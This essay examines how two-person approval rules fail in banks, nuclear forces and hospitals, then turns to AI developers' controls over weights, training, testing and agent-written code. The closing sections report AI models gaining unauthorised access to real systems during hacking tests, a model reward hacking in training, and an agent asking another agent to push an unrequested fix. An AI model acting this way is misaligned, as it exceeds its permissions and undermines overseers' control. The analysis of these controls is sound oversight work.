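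Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi have tested process mining on real purchasing data. Their 2012 paper, *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing*, used data from a large European financial company, and their 2014 paper, *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, used data from a leading global bank. In the 2014 study, they found payments without approval and breaches of separation of duties that the bank's internal auditors had missed when they examined the same data by ordinary methods. This is good evidence that process mining finds breaches that conventional audits overlook, but it comes from one bank and is weak evidence of how often other firms' payments lack a second approval.

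Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of event logs*, examined the full log of a large European bank. They first separated acceptable paths from notable ones, then tested whether employees had broken the separation of duties. They also checked the timing of events and whether the same employees were involved in several possible violations. This last check helps with interpretation, because 30 self-approvals by one employee suggest deliberate misconduct more strongly than one each by 30 employees, which could result from a confusing screen.

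Deciding which paths are acceptable is the hardest step. A firm may approve its rent once a year and pay it monthly, so a simple search would flag 12 payments without their own approval. If an analyst leaves such cases in, the real breaches are hard to find among hundreds of false alarms. But the analyst usually has to ask managers which paths are normal, and managers who have tolerated a shortcut for years may describe it as normal. An auditor should compare the list of acceptable paths with the written rule and have someone outside the department approve any difference.

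### Software changes

Software companies use a two-person rule called code review. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads and approves it, and the programmer merges it into the shared code. The platform that stores the code usually records the author, the approver, the time and the exact version. An auditor can therefore calculate review coverage, the share of merged changes that somebody other than the author approved.

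The share of changes that a second person reviewed depends on what counts as review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company merges 1,000 changes in three months and that 960 have an approval from a second account. In 60 of the 960, the author edited the code after the approval, so a second person approved the final version of only 900. The platform also records which files the approver opened, and in 780 cases the approver opened every changed file. The company could report coverage of 96, 90 or 78 per cent. Even the lowest figure is an upper limit on the share that somebody read carefully, because an approver can open a file without reading it.

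Approval times give some further evidence of whether approvers read the code. If a colleague approves a 600-line change 40 seconds after the author submits it, the colleague would have had to read 15 lines a second to read it all. But the two may have written the code together, in which case the approver already knew it but was hardly an independent check. Comments are also imperfect evidence. A comment on a subtle fault shows that somebody read that part, but a good one-line change may need no comment. A firm can test approvers better by planting harmless faults in a sample of changes, as it can with payments.

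Users of open-source software face a further problem, because they download a packaged release and seldom look at the repository where the review took place. In 2022 Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams measured how much of the code in updates to popular packages had been reviewed. Updates were often only partly reviewed, and few packages had full review for every update studied. Some updates also contained files that the researchers could not trace to the public repository. Many of these files had an innocent explanation, such as being generated by a program, but a coverage rate calculated from the repository would leave them out.

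These findings cover volunteer projects as well as companies' products, and many volunteer projects have only one active maintainer. An unreviewed change breaks no rule if the project never promised a second reviewer. A company that requires a second reviewer for its own code but automatically installs packages from these projects may still be running code that only one person has read.

### Emergency access that becomes routine

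Break-glass access should leave a record, so it is easier to count than exceptions that go unrecorded. Hospitals have long experience with it. Their record systems normally limit staff to their own patients, but a doctor in an emergency cannot wait for permission, so the system lets the doctor open another patient's record after giving a reason.

Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital in 2006. So many staff used the exception routes, and so often, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The hospital could not realistically audit the entries for misuse, because there were too many and staff often gave standard or uninformative reasons.

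This can happen without anyone meaning to break a rule. Designers of an access system have to guess who will need which records, but patients move between wards and specialists advise on patients who are not theirs. Staff use the emergency route because it takes seconds, while applying for standing permission may take days. New colleagues learn this as the normal way to work, and after a few months they click through the warning on the screen as routinely as any other box.

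Reviewing every entry then takes an unmanageable amount of time. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each use. At 100 uses a month, review takes about 17 hours. At 10,000 uses it takes about 1,670 hours, or the work of ten full-time staff. If five uses a month are improper, they make up one in 20 entries at the lower volume and one in 2,000 at the higher. A reviewer who has time to check only 100 of the 10,000 entries, chosen at random, has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five.

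An organisation can reduce use of the emergency route by giving people ordinary access for recurring needs. But more people can then act alone at any time, which is the risk Sagan raised about extra guards. Wider access is often the better choice for a hospital, where a delay can harm a patient. A developer guarding something that one person can copy in minutes has more reason to accept the delay or keep a second person on call.

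A count of zero emergency uses also needs investigation. It may mean there were no emergencies, or that the emergency route is so slow or embarrassing to use that staff have found an unrecorded way round it. A reviewer can compare the count with events that should have led to some use, such as system failures at night. If a company had 20 night-time failures in a year and staff used emergency access for none of them, the reviewer should ask how staff fixed the failures.

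### What machine records miss

None of these records can show whether the second person thought about the decision. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia tested part of the system that shuts down the reactor. According to the plant's owner, they did not follow the procedure and then made up the data they entered. Yet two people did the job, the form was complete, and a door record would probably have confirmed that both were where they should have been.

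Shared credentials cause a different error. If a manager lends an assistant a password, one person can enter both approvals for a payment. The record can also show one person where there were two, if one holds the door for the other. Fingerprint readers and personal security keys reduce this risk, as does comparison with a third record, such as the duty roster. For example, an approval should be questioned if the approver was on a flight at the time.

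Comparing machine records with signatures does not reveal acts outside the logged system, because neither record contains them. Industrial radiographers, who use radioactive sources to look for flaws in metal, often work at temporary sites with no card reader. In December 2024, the NRC banned a manager at the radiography company Titan from licensed work for three years for deliberately telling a radiographer to work without the second qualified person that the rules require. If the site had no badge records, comparing them with signatures could not have revealed that the second person was missing. The people on the site knew, which is why investigators rely so heavily on witnesses.

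The records also need protection from the people they cover. The Seabrook comparison was convincing because the security department, rather than the operators, kept the door data. An administrator who can edit both the door record and the access list could remove a mismatch before anybody looked for one. Organisations therefore often copy each entry, as it occurs, to a separate system that the administrators cannot change, and have someone without access to the room do the reconciliation.

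## Investigations after a failure

A door record can show that one person was alone in a room, but not why the second person stayed away or why both people signed. Courts, disciplinary boards and accident investigators can often find out by questioning those involved.

Investigations cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they are much better at showing how two-person rules fail than how often. Witnesses may also be defending a job or a colleague, so the most convincing testimony is usually testimony that harms the person giving it.

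### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent about $894 million of its own money to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. After a trial in New York, Judge Jesse Furman established how the mistake happened, and the Second Circuit's appeal decision, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), repeated his account almost word for word.

Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Revlon did not have to repay the loan until 2023, but on 11 August 2020 it wanted to pay the interest that had built up. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everything. Staff would then direct the principal (the amount borrowed) to a "wash account" inside the bank, so that only the interest went out.

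Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, three people had to approve the transaction. A maker entered it, a checker verified it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave final approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but handled only Citibank business.

By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to select the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields and enter the wash account's number in each. Citibank's manual explained this, but the maker filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. The checker and the approver also believed that one field was enough, and the approver confirmed by email that the principal was going to the wash account. The screen warned that funds would leave the bank but did not show the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave.

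Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Staff at first blamed a software fault, which suggests they firmly believed they had entered the payment correctly.

An auditor who sampled that day's payments would have found three approvals from three authorised people, and an email in which the last of them mentioned the right risk. That approver did check what he thought he had to check, so he was not signing blindly. Only the trial evidence showed that all three had misunderstood the software in the same way. Whaley and Kelly thought this kind of lasting misunderstanding made one failure lead to another.

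A fourth approver from the same team would probably have made the same mistake. Someone with the manual open could have caught it, as could anyone who saw the total about to leave the bank, which was about $900 million when the interest was about $8 million.

Furman remarked that Citibank's controls had generally worked and treated a mistake of this size as unprecedented. But he was deciding whether the lenders could reasonably have thought the payment was deliberate, not measuring an error rate. The lawsuit also gave the lenders an unusual interest in making Citibank's controls look reliable, while Citibank stood to gain if its own mistake looked obvious. "Unprecedented" was too strong, because Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) lists five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars that had become public since 2014. Five is still tiny compared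 with the number of large payments banks make.

Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. Furman ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. The Second Circuit set his judgment aside in September 2022. It found that the lenders had enough warning that the payment was a mistake, since Revlon seemed deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value. It also found that Revlon did not yet owe them the principal. The appeal judges accepted Furman's account of the three approvals, so his explanation of what went wrong inside the bank still stands.

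### $81 trillion instead of $280

Citi's next well-known mistake, in April 2024, became public through a leak. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (Irish Times, 2025), a Financial Times report, describes it based on an internal account and people familiar with the event.

Four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil had triggered a sanctions check at Citi. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the user had to delete. The employee did not delete them. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, missed the mistake. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after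 the mistaken credit appeared, and Citi reversed it several hours later.

The amount was about 290 billion times too large and more than 30 times Citi's total assets. Swain and Guttmann expected people to catch strange-looking errors far more often than plausible ones, and this one looked very strange. The second official may not have looked at the amount, or may have known that it should be $280 and seen that figure because they expected it. Investigators would need to ask, since the published account includes nothing from the first two employees. The third employee saw the error in a different form, because they were looking at balances instead of the payment screen.

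A Citi spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* said that the bank could not have executed a payment of this size, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is plausible, since no bank has $81 trillion to send. But a typing error of $500 million would have been much harder to notice, and the Revlon payment shows that sums of that order can leave the bank.

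The Financial Times also obtained an internal report that listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citi in 2024 and 13 in 2023, meaning cases where the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Several former regulators and bank risk managers called near misses above $1 billion unusual for American banks. They may well be right, but American banks do not have to report near misses, so there are no comprehensive public figures to compare. A bank that looks for and records its mistakes will also have a longer list than one that doesn't.

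### Missile crews and the open door

The US Air Force keeps two officers in each underground centre that controls its long-range nuclear missiles. They work 24-hour shifts and may take turns to sleep, but only while the heavy blast door at the entrance is shut. Under the written rule, "both must be awake and capable of detecting an unauthorized act" if the door is open or anybody else is present.

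In 2013 the Air Force punished two crews for breaking this rule, as the Associated Press reported in *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, carried by CBS News. In the first case, in April at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, an officer left the door open to receive a food delivery from the on-site chef while the other officer was on an authorised sleep break, according to an Air Force statement in Fox 13 Now's *missile doors left open while air force nuclear officer slept* (2013). The Associated Press learnt of the case from an internal email.

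In the second case, in May, a maintenance worker entered a launch centre at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, realised that the deputy crew commander was asleep with the door open, and reported it. The deputy denied it at first, but later confessed and said that her commander had encouraged her to lie. Without the worker's report, the two officers could have given matching false accounts, as the Turkey Point technicians did about the pump.

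The most useful evidence came from questioning in the April case, when one of the two officers admitted to having done the same thing a few times before without getting caught. This is more convincing than an anonymous claim because the admission did the officer no good. Officials who knew the missile force also told the Associated Press, anonymously, that other violations had gone undetected. Talking Points Memo's *Air Force Officers Trusted With Nuke Launch Keys Left Blast Door Open* carried a version of the report in which these had happened "many more times" than the punished cases, while the CBS News version has only "more times". Neither gives a number.

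The two punishments are a poor guide to how often crews broke the rule. The Air Force then had 450 of these missiles and each centre controlled ten, so crews in 45 centres worked about 33,000 shifts in two years. An Air Force spokesman said that these were the only disciplinary cases over the blast door in at least two years, which is about one case per 16,000 shifts. If crews had broken the rule in one shift in 100, there would have been about 330 breaches, and the Air Force would have punished fewer than 1 per cent of them. The officer's admission makes a rate of about one in 100 more plausible than one in 16,000, but the evidence does not show whether the rate was closer to one in 100 or one in 1,000.

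Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who commanded the force, called the breaches a problem of discipline, not training. The officers do seem to have known the rule, since they lied about breaking it. But following it meant waking a colleague or going without a meal. The officer who left the door open at Minot lost $2,246 in pay for each of two months. If crews were caught in 2 of 330 breaches, the expected loss was about $27 per breach, although a reprimand on an officer's record could cost far more in the long run.

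The crews may also have thought the door was unimportant. An intruder would have had to get past armed patrols, security cameras and a guarded elevator before reaching it, and the Air Force said these safeguards had kept the missiles secure. Sagan warned that people take more risks when they feel protected by other defences, and officers who trust the fence and the guards have less reason to get up and wake a colleague.

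### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

The Minot base had a more serious failure six years earlier. On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. All 12 of its cruise missiles, six under each wing, should have had dummy payloads, but the six under one wing still had their nuclear warheads.

Major General Douglas Raaberg questioned more than 70 witnesses in 19 days and, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, traced the mistake to the paperwork. The munitions squadron at Minot had a formal weekly schedule, but its staff ignored it and worked from informal slides that a junior airman prepared. In August somebody changed which missiles were to be moved, but the change did not reach every version of the plan, so the schedule that the wing commander approved told crews to fetch missiles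 that still carried nuclear warheads. The squadron's representatives had signed a cover sheet each week without reviewing the full schedule. Raaberg wrote that the supervisors "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received".

The crews could still have caught the error by looking at the missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) lists five checks that they skipped or cut short:

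1. At about 8 a.m. on 29 August, staff in the storage area did not examine all the sets of missiles there.
2. The crew with the trailer started hooking up the missiles while inspections were still under way.
3. The same crew did not verify the nuclear set, which meant shining a flashlight through a small window in each missile to see whether the warhead was real.
4. At about 9:25 a.m. the munitions control centre did not consult a database that would have flagged one set as unprepared.
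5. The next morning the bomber's radar navigator, who had to check all 12 missiles, looked at one.

According to the testimony, the third lapse happened because an airman accepted a co-worker's word in place of a check. He had checked the first set of missiles himself, but noticed that nobody was at the second with a flashlight. He asked a co-worker standing beside it whether it was "good to go", and the co-worker said it was. A completed checklist would not have recorded this exchange, and the co-worker may have been passing on an assumption.

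The navigator said that he had been trained to do only a spot check. He had an obvious reason to say so, but other members of his squadron agreed that spot checks had become the custom, though they thought a proper one included both wings. The navigator happened to choose a missile on the right wing, where the payloads were harmless. All six missiles on each wing were alike, so checking one missile at random had an even chance of exposing the error, and checking one on each wing would certainly have exposed it.

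That evening, about nine hours after the bomber landed at Barksdale, a member of the unloading crew noticed something odd and called a supervisor, who discovered the error by shining a flashlight through the window. The crew at Minot had skipped the same check. Until then, the bomber had stood without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. The Air Force dismissed three commanders and disciplined others, according to Baker (2007), in *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

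These safeguards were a chain of checks by successive people, not strictly a two-person rule. Minot also applied two-person rules to its warheads. Nobody could be alone with them in the storage shelters, and a tow team had two people. According to Raaberg, the tow team had to do the flashlight check or ensure that somebody had done it. Two people could therefore feel they had met the requirement by asking a third. The flight could have happened even with two people present at every step, because nothing in the sequence required anybody to be alone with a weapon.

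### Punjab National Bank

Nobody at Citibank or Minot meant to cause harm, but the failure at Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, involved fraud. In February 2018 the bank announced that it had found about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. Staff there had issued guarantees that let companies linked to a well-known jeweller borrow from other banks abroad.

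According to India's Central Bureau of Investigation, a deputy manager and a junior colleague sent these guarantees through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another, without entering them in the bank's own ledger. SWIFT messages had to pass through a maker-checker procedure, which protects a bank against one dishonest employee but not against two working together. The bureau's account is an accusation in a criminal case, but the bank's own announcement and the missing ledger entries are enough to establish that the control failed, whoever was to blame.

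A second control, a daily comparison of the bank's SWIFT messages with its ledger, should have limited the damage. It would have exposed a missing entry within 24 hours, however many employees had conspired to leave it out. But the two systems were not linked, and the fraud went on for years. Inspectors who started from the ledger could not find guarantees missing from it. India's central bank later said it had warned banks at least three times since August 2016 about possible misuse of SWIFT. After the fraud, it gave them until the end of April 2018 to connect SWIFT to their ledgers.

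The bank had also left the deputy manager at the same branch for about seven years, far longer than intended under its rotation policy. The fraud surfaced in January 2018, after he had retired, when the companies asked for new guarantees and the remaining staff asked them for cash to cover the full amount. The companies replied that they had never had to do this before, so the staff looked for the earlier guarantees in the ledger and found none. Regular rotation might have exposed the missing entries years earlier.

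### Which failures a stricter rule would have stopped

In these cases, changing what the two people had to do or see would have helped more than adding a third signature, which people often ask for after a two-person rule fails.

| Case | Why the check failed | Would one more approver have stopped it? | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment, 2020 | Three people shared a false belief | Unlikely, if from the same team | Showing the approver the total leaving the bank |
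| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Unclear; two people missed an absurd amount | Possibly | A limit on the amount the screen accepts |
| Missile crews, 2013 | Following the rule was inconvenient | No | Meals outside sleep breaks; a door alarm that a distant office monitors |
| Minot flight, 2007 | People relied on earlier checks | No, since five checks had already failed | Requiring each person to look and to record what they saw |
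| Punjab National Bank, 2018 | Two employees allegedly colluded | Possibly, if from outside the branch | Daily comparison of messages and ledger |

The rules for the missile crews and the B-52's navigator were already strict enough. If the navigator had checked all 12 missiles, the warheads would have stayed at Minot, and if the officers had kept the door shut, they would not have been punished. Stricter rules would have required more of the effort that people were already avoiding. Citibank's manual was also correct, but its staff thought they were following it, so demanding more discipline would not have helped.

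Only the Mumbai fraud called for a stricter two-person rule, such as requiring an approver at another office whom the first employee did not choose and seldom met. That would have made collusion harder, but the jeweller's companies stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to make bribing a third person worthwhile too. The comparison with the ledger would therefore have been more reliable protection.

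In four of the five cases, people outside the group that should have prevented the failure exposed it: the employee who looked at Citi's balances, the maintenance worker at Malmstrom, the unloading crew at Barksdale, and the staff who dealt with the jeweller's companies after the deputy manager retired. This is partly a selection effect, because an error that the second person catches in time never leads to an investigation. Investigations therefore leave out the successes of a two-person rule, as well as the failures that nobody noticed.

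## Two-person rules for AI operations today

Outsiders know far less about approvals at AI developers than about those in the Citibank and Minot failures, where courts and investigators could find out what each person had believed when they approved something. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both written that employees need another person's approval to access model weights. They have published less about who must approve other high-risk AI operations, and their main documents on the subject give no figures on how often staff follow the rules.

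### Six high-risk operations

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic called "two-party control" necessary and proposed it for "all systems involved in the development, training, hosting, and deployment of frontier AI models". Under this design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets temporary access. Read literally, the proposal covers all six operations in the table.

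| Operation | What one person could do wrong alone | Can colleagues undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Take the model out of the company, or leave a copy on an unprotected machine | No, once a copy is outside |
| Starting or resuming a large training run | Restart a run that colleagues stopped for safety reasons, or train on faulty tasks | Mostly, by going back to an earlier version of the model |
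| Switching off safeguards for a test | Leave them off afterwards, or switch them off for too many users | Only partly, because they cannot recall what the model has already told people |
| Giving AI agents live internet access | Connect a test that everyone else believes is sealed off | Only partly, because the agents may already have damaged outside systems |
| Releasing a model inside the company | Give staff a model before anybody has finished testing it | Mostly, although changes that the model made to internal systems may remain |
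| Merging changes to training or monitoring code | Introduce a fault, or disable an alarm | Yes, if somebody notices |

A two-person rule requires approval before an action is taken, so it is most useful where the damage can't be repaired later. Copying model weights is the clearest case. Code changes are easier to reverse, so an AI developer could reasonably allow many of them without a second person's approval and review a sample afterwards. A change that disables the alarm the reviewers rely on would still need approval first.

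### Access to model weights

Anthropic adopted a two-person rule for access to model weights as part of its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it activated in May 2025 when it released the model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and "obtain authorization from a second party at the time of the request". The permission expires automatically.

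The second person here acts much like a checker at a bank. They see a request and a reason, and can refuse if the reason looks odd or the colleague is supposed to be on holiday. Unlike an Air Force partner, they do not have to watch what happens next, so the first person can work alone until the permission expires. Anthropic claimed the modest benefit that an attacker who took over one employee's account would be less likely to reach the weights.

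The ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from the people who use this system, because Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. John Walker, whose job gave him the Navy's cryptographic material, would have belonged to the equivalent group. The second approval may still deter or stop such a person, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole were good enough to do so.

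The company also acknowledged exceptions, and its planned improvements included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better measures of how quickly staff resolved them. It did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any involved the two-person rule, which was one of more than 100 new controls.

A two-person rule for access requests could have a perfect compliance record even if most access came through standing accounts, which can enter without a new approval each time. The number of standing accounts therefore matters too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that since April the company had cut the number of accounts, whether used by people or by software, with standing access to the systems where it keeps weights or customer data. It groups weights with customer data and gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether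 some employees could still reach weights alone after May 2025.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights, an ASL-3 measure that does not depend on the approver's attention. As a hypothetical example, if the weights took up two terabytes and no more than 20 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, copying them all without detection would take 100 days. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it hoped to lower them until undetected theft became very difficult.

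OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to approvers chosen by policy. Access to sensitive resources, such as research storage that contains model weights, "requires multi-party approval", and the permission expires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite about this requirement. It lists encryption, monitoring and access controls for unreleased weights, "e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". Because multi-party approval is only an example here, the sentence would be true even if OpenAI used it for only some weights. The framework also doesn't specify whether "multi-party" means a requester and one approver or more people.

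### What outside standards add

The wording of OpenAI's governance framework matters because the framework is also the company's public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and its published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. An official reading it would learn that OpenAI uses approval by more than one person for some acts, but not which acts or how often staff obtain it.

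OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it has not adhered to the European code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix this. It does not promise to publish any failures it finds, so outsiders may see a corrected framework without learning what went wrong.

In 2024, RAND proposed a scale of security levels for model weights. Companies may be unable to reach the highest levels on their own. An unofficial summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy, attributes to RAND the view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by governments that specifically target the company. This is a realistic limit for a two-person rule too, since a foreign intelligence service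 has more ways than a lone thief to recruit two employees.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* states that implementing the ASL-3 standard as a whole "did prove feasible". This is good evidence that a developer can build these controls and keep operating, but weaker evidence that staff follow them.

### Training runs and releases

Anthropic has described several decisions to stop and restart training, but has not said who had to agree to them. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and each one needed a new certification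 before it could enter another training run.

Certification could work as a two-person rule if the certifier is not the environment's owner, but Anthropic did not say whether this was the case. It did report that in an earlier check, automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training too long. The company was creating environments faster than it could vet them, so the reviewers may have been short of time, like the nurses who could not find a colleague.

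Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also require a second reviewer for dismissals alone, which would take much less work than having two people review everything. If monitors flagged 100 of 1,000 environments and the first reviewer wanted to dismiss 40 of the warnings, the second reviewer would check 40 cases instead of 1,000.

A second person who approved only the start of a run would miss many of these problems. Anthropic found, for example, that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on a model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach the model to hide what it is doing. An approver would have noticed this only by reading the configuration or seeing the output of a program that checked it.

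In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of changes to its research processes, naming three safeguards: monitoring, alignment (which makes harmful or unauthorised acts by a model less likely) and security measures that limit what AI systems can reach. All three constrain the model, whereas a rule about restarting a run would constrain the people in charge, who may be under pressure to make up for lost time.

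OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* involves several people in release decisions but gives them unequal power. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group has no veto in this description, so it is closer to an expert adviser than to one of the two keyholders on a Titan II crew.

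Internal releases are less clearly covered. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models the company has released externally and, "in some cases", to those it uses internally. It allows a model to be approved for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not specify who gives this approval.

Other developers' policies have comparable provisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists, among the shared elements, conditions for halting development or deployment and an intention to set up internal and external oversight. An intention to set up oversight commits a company to much less than a rule that two named people must agree.

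### Tests without safeguards

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations of their hacking ability. The testers deliberately ran these evaluations without the usual safeguards. The models should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment left a connection open.

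In its August account, Anthropic does not say who set the configuration, whether one person did it alone, or whether anyone else had to approve it, so there is no basis for calling the incidents a breach of a two-person rule. The company did admit that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration itself.

Even if an approval rule had existed, it might not have helped, because such a rule applies only when somebody asks for internet access. Here the access was open by mistake, so there may have been no request for a second person to refuse. A check of the environment just before the test, like the flashlight inspection at Minot, would have been more likely to help.

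Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify the configuration before each evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox under close human supervision, and a monitor should end the exercise if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

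The practices do not require the verifier to be a different person from the one who built the environment. If one person does both, the check will probably miss any misunderstanding they have about the network. Trying to reach the outside world is better evidence than rereading the settings, because the result does not depend on what the tester believes. In one of the July cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which a second person seeing the exercise for the first time could well have questioned.

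The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August in which Claude Mythos 5, again running without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case the testers had deliberately given it access, and a second person could have reviewed that decision. Anthropic's account does not mention whether the institute required such a review.

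The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a 2026 letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its records of the tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter, which was critical of the company, argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has confirmed that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation, and has acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation records. A 10 per cent sample, for example, would have about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of three bad records.

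The models' good behaviour was not a dependable second layer either. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Testers who assume a model will stop when it sees something wrong have a reason to be less careful with the network settings, the kind of risk-taking Sagan described.

Safeguards can also be off for a long time for reasons other than testing. Anthropic introduced classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, in the same May 2025 report as its rule for weights. These classifiers did not run on the company's contractor traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on a risk report Anthropic published in August. If somebody chose to exempt the contractors, a second approver could have asked why and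 for how long. If the traffic was never routed through the classifiers in the first place, there would have been no request to approve, and only a regular comparison of all traffic with the traffic the classifiers checked would have revealed the gap.

Anthropic's 2025 report set out how exemptions work for outside customers. The company can lift certain classifier blocks for organisations it has vetted, while continuing to monitor them, and can restore the blocks if it sees misuse. The rule covers which customers qualify, but not how many employees must agree to an exemption.

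### Code that AI agents write

Two-person rules for code depended on people having time to read it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, reports that Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code the company merges and that the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as from 2021 to 2025. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, he writes, the speed of human review limited how fast the company could move.

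Anthropic responded by dividing its code according to risk. Some parts still require strict human approval. In lower-risk parts, several AI agents review each change, each looking for a narrow class of problem, and they can approve it. An agent may therefore write a change and other agents approve it before any person has read it. The system logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people later examine a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton does not give the share of changes approved by agents or the size of the sample.

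Some of his figures suggest that the agents are useful reviewers. The share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after Anthropic began requiring agents to prove that each finding was valid. The company also estimates that its automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Those bugs had got past the reviews in place at the time, so this is an estimate of what the agents add to earlier checks. But the company made the estimate itself, in hindsight, and about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

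Clinton also cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19 per cent of its code changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime caused by faulty changes fell by 35 per cent. This is encouraging evidence about honest mistakes, which tend to break things, but it is weak evidence about sabotage, because a change that secretly weakens a monitor causes no downtime.

Human approval can also involve fewer people than accounts. Clinton writes that engineers now concentrate on "directing, setting intent, and owning final approval". If the same engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, the log lists different accounts as author and approver, but only one person has taken part. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, each approved from an account other than the author's, but in 300 of them the approver had instructed the agent. The apparent rate of second-person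 review is 100 per cent, but the true rate is at most 70 per cent. A developer can measure the difference only if it records who instructed each agent. Clinton does not say whether Anthropic requires the approver to be someone other than the person who instructed the agent.

The company has openly removed the second person from one process. Security staff used to review the design of each new project, but a team may now approve its own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers as long as the rating is reliable.

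Clinton describes an incident response agent at Anthropic that can write documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems, but cannot change code. After an upgrade to its underlying model, the agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix, though nobody had told it to do so. The request went no further than a step that required human review.

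The engineers had separated the two agents' duties by giving them different permissions, but the separation failed because one agent could ask the other for help. Neither agent needed a dishonest motive, since both presumably took fixing the fault to be their job. Clinton concluded that limits on an agent must account for the other agents it can reach. The human check worked this time, but one success doesn't show how often such checks fail.

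Anthropic treats its agents as a new type of insider threat and sends every automated approval and every message between agents to a central security log. However, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, still lists "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" as a goal for January 2027. The company publishes only a redacted version of the roadmap, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full version contains further two-person rules.

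### How people answer agents' requests

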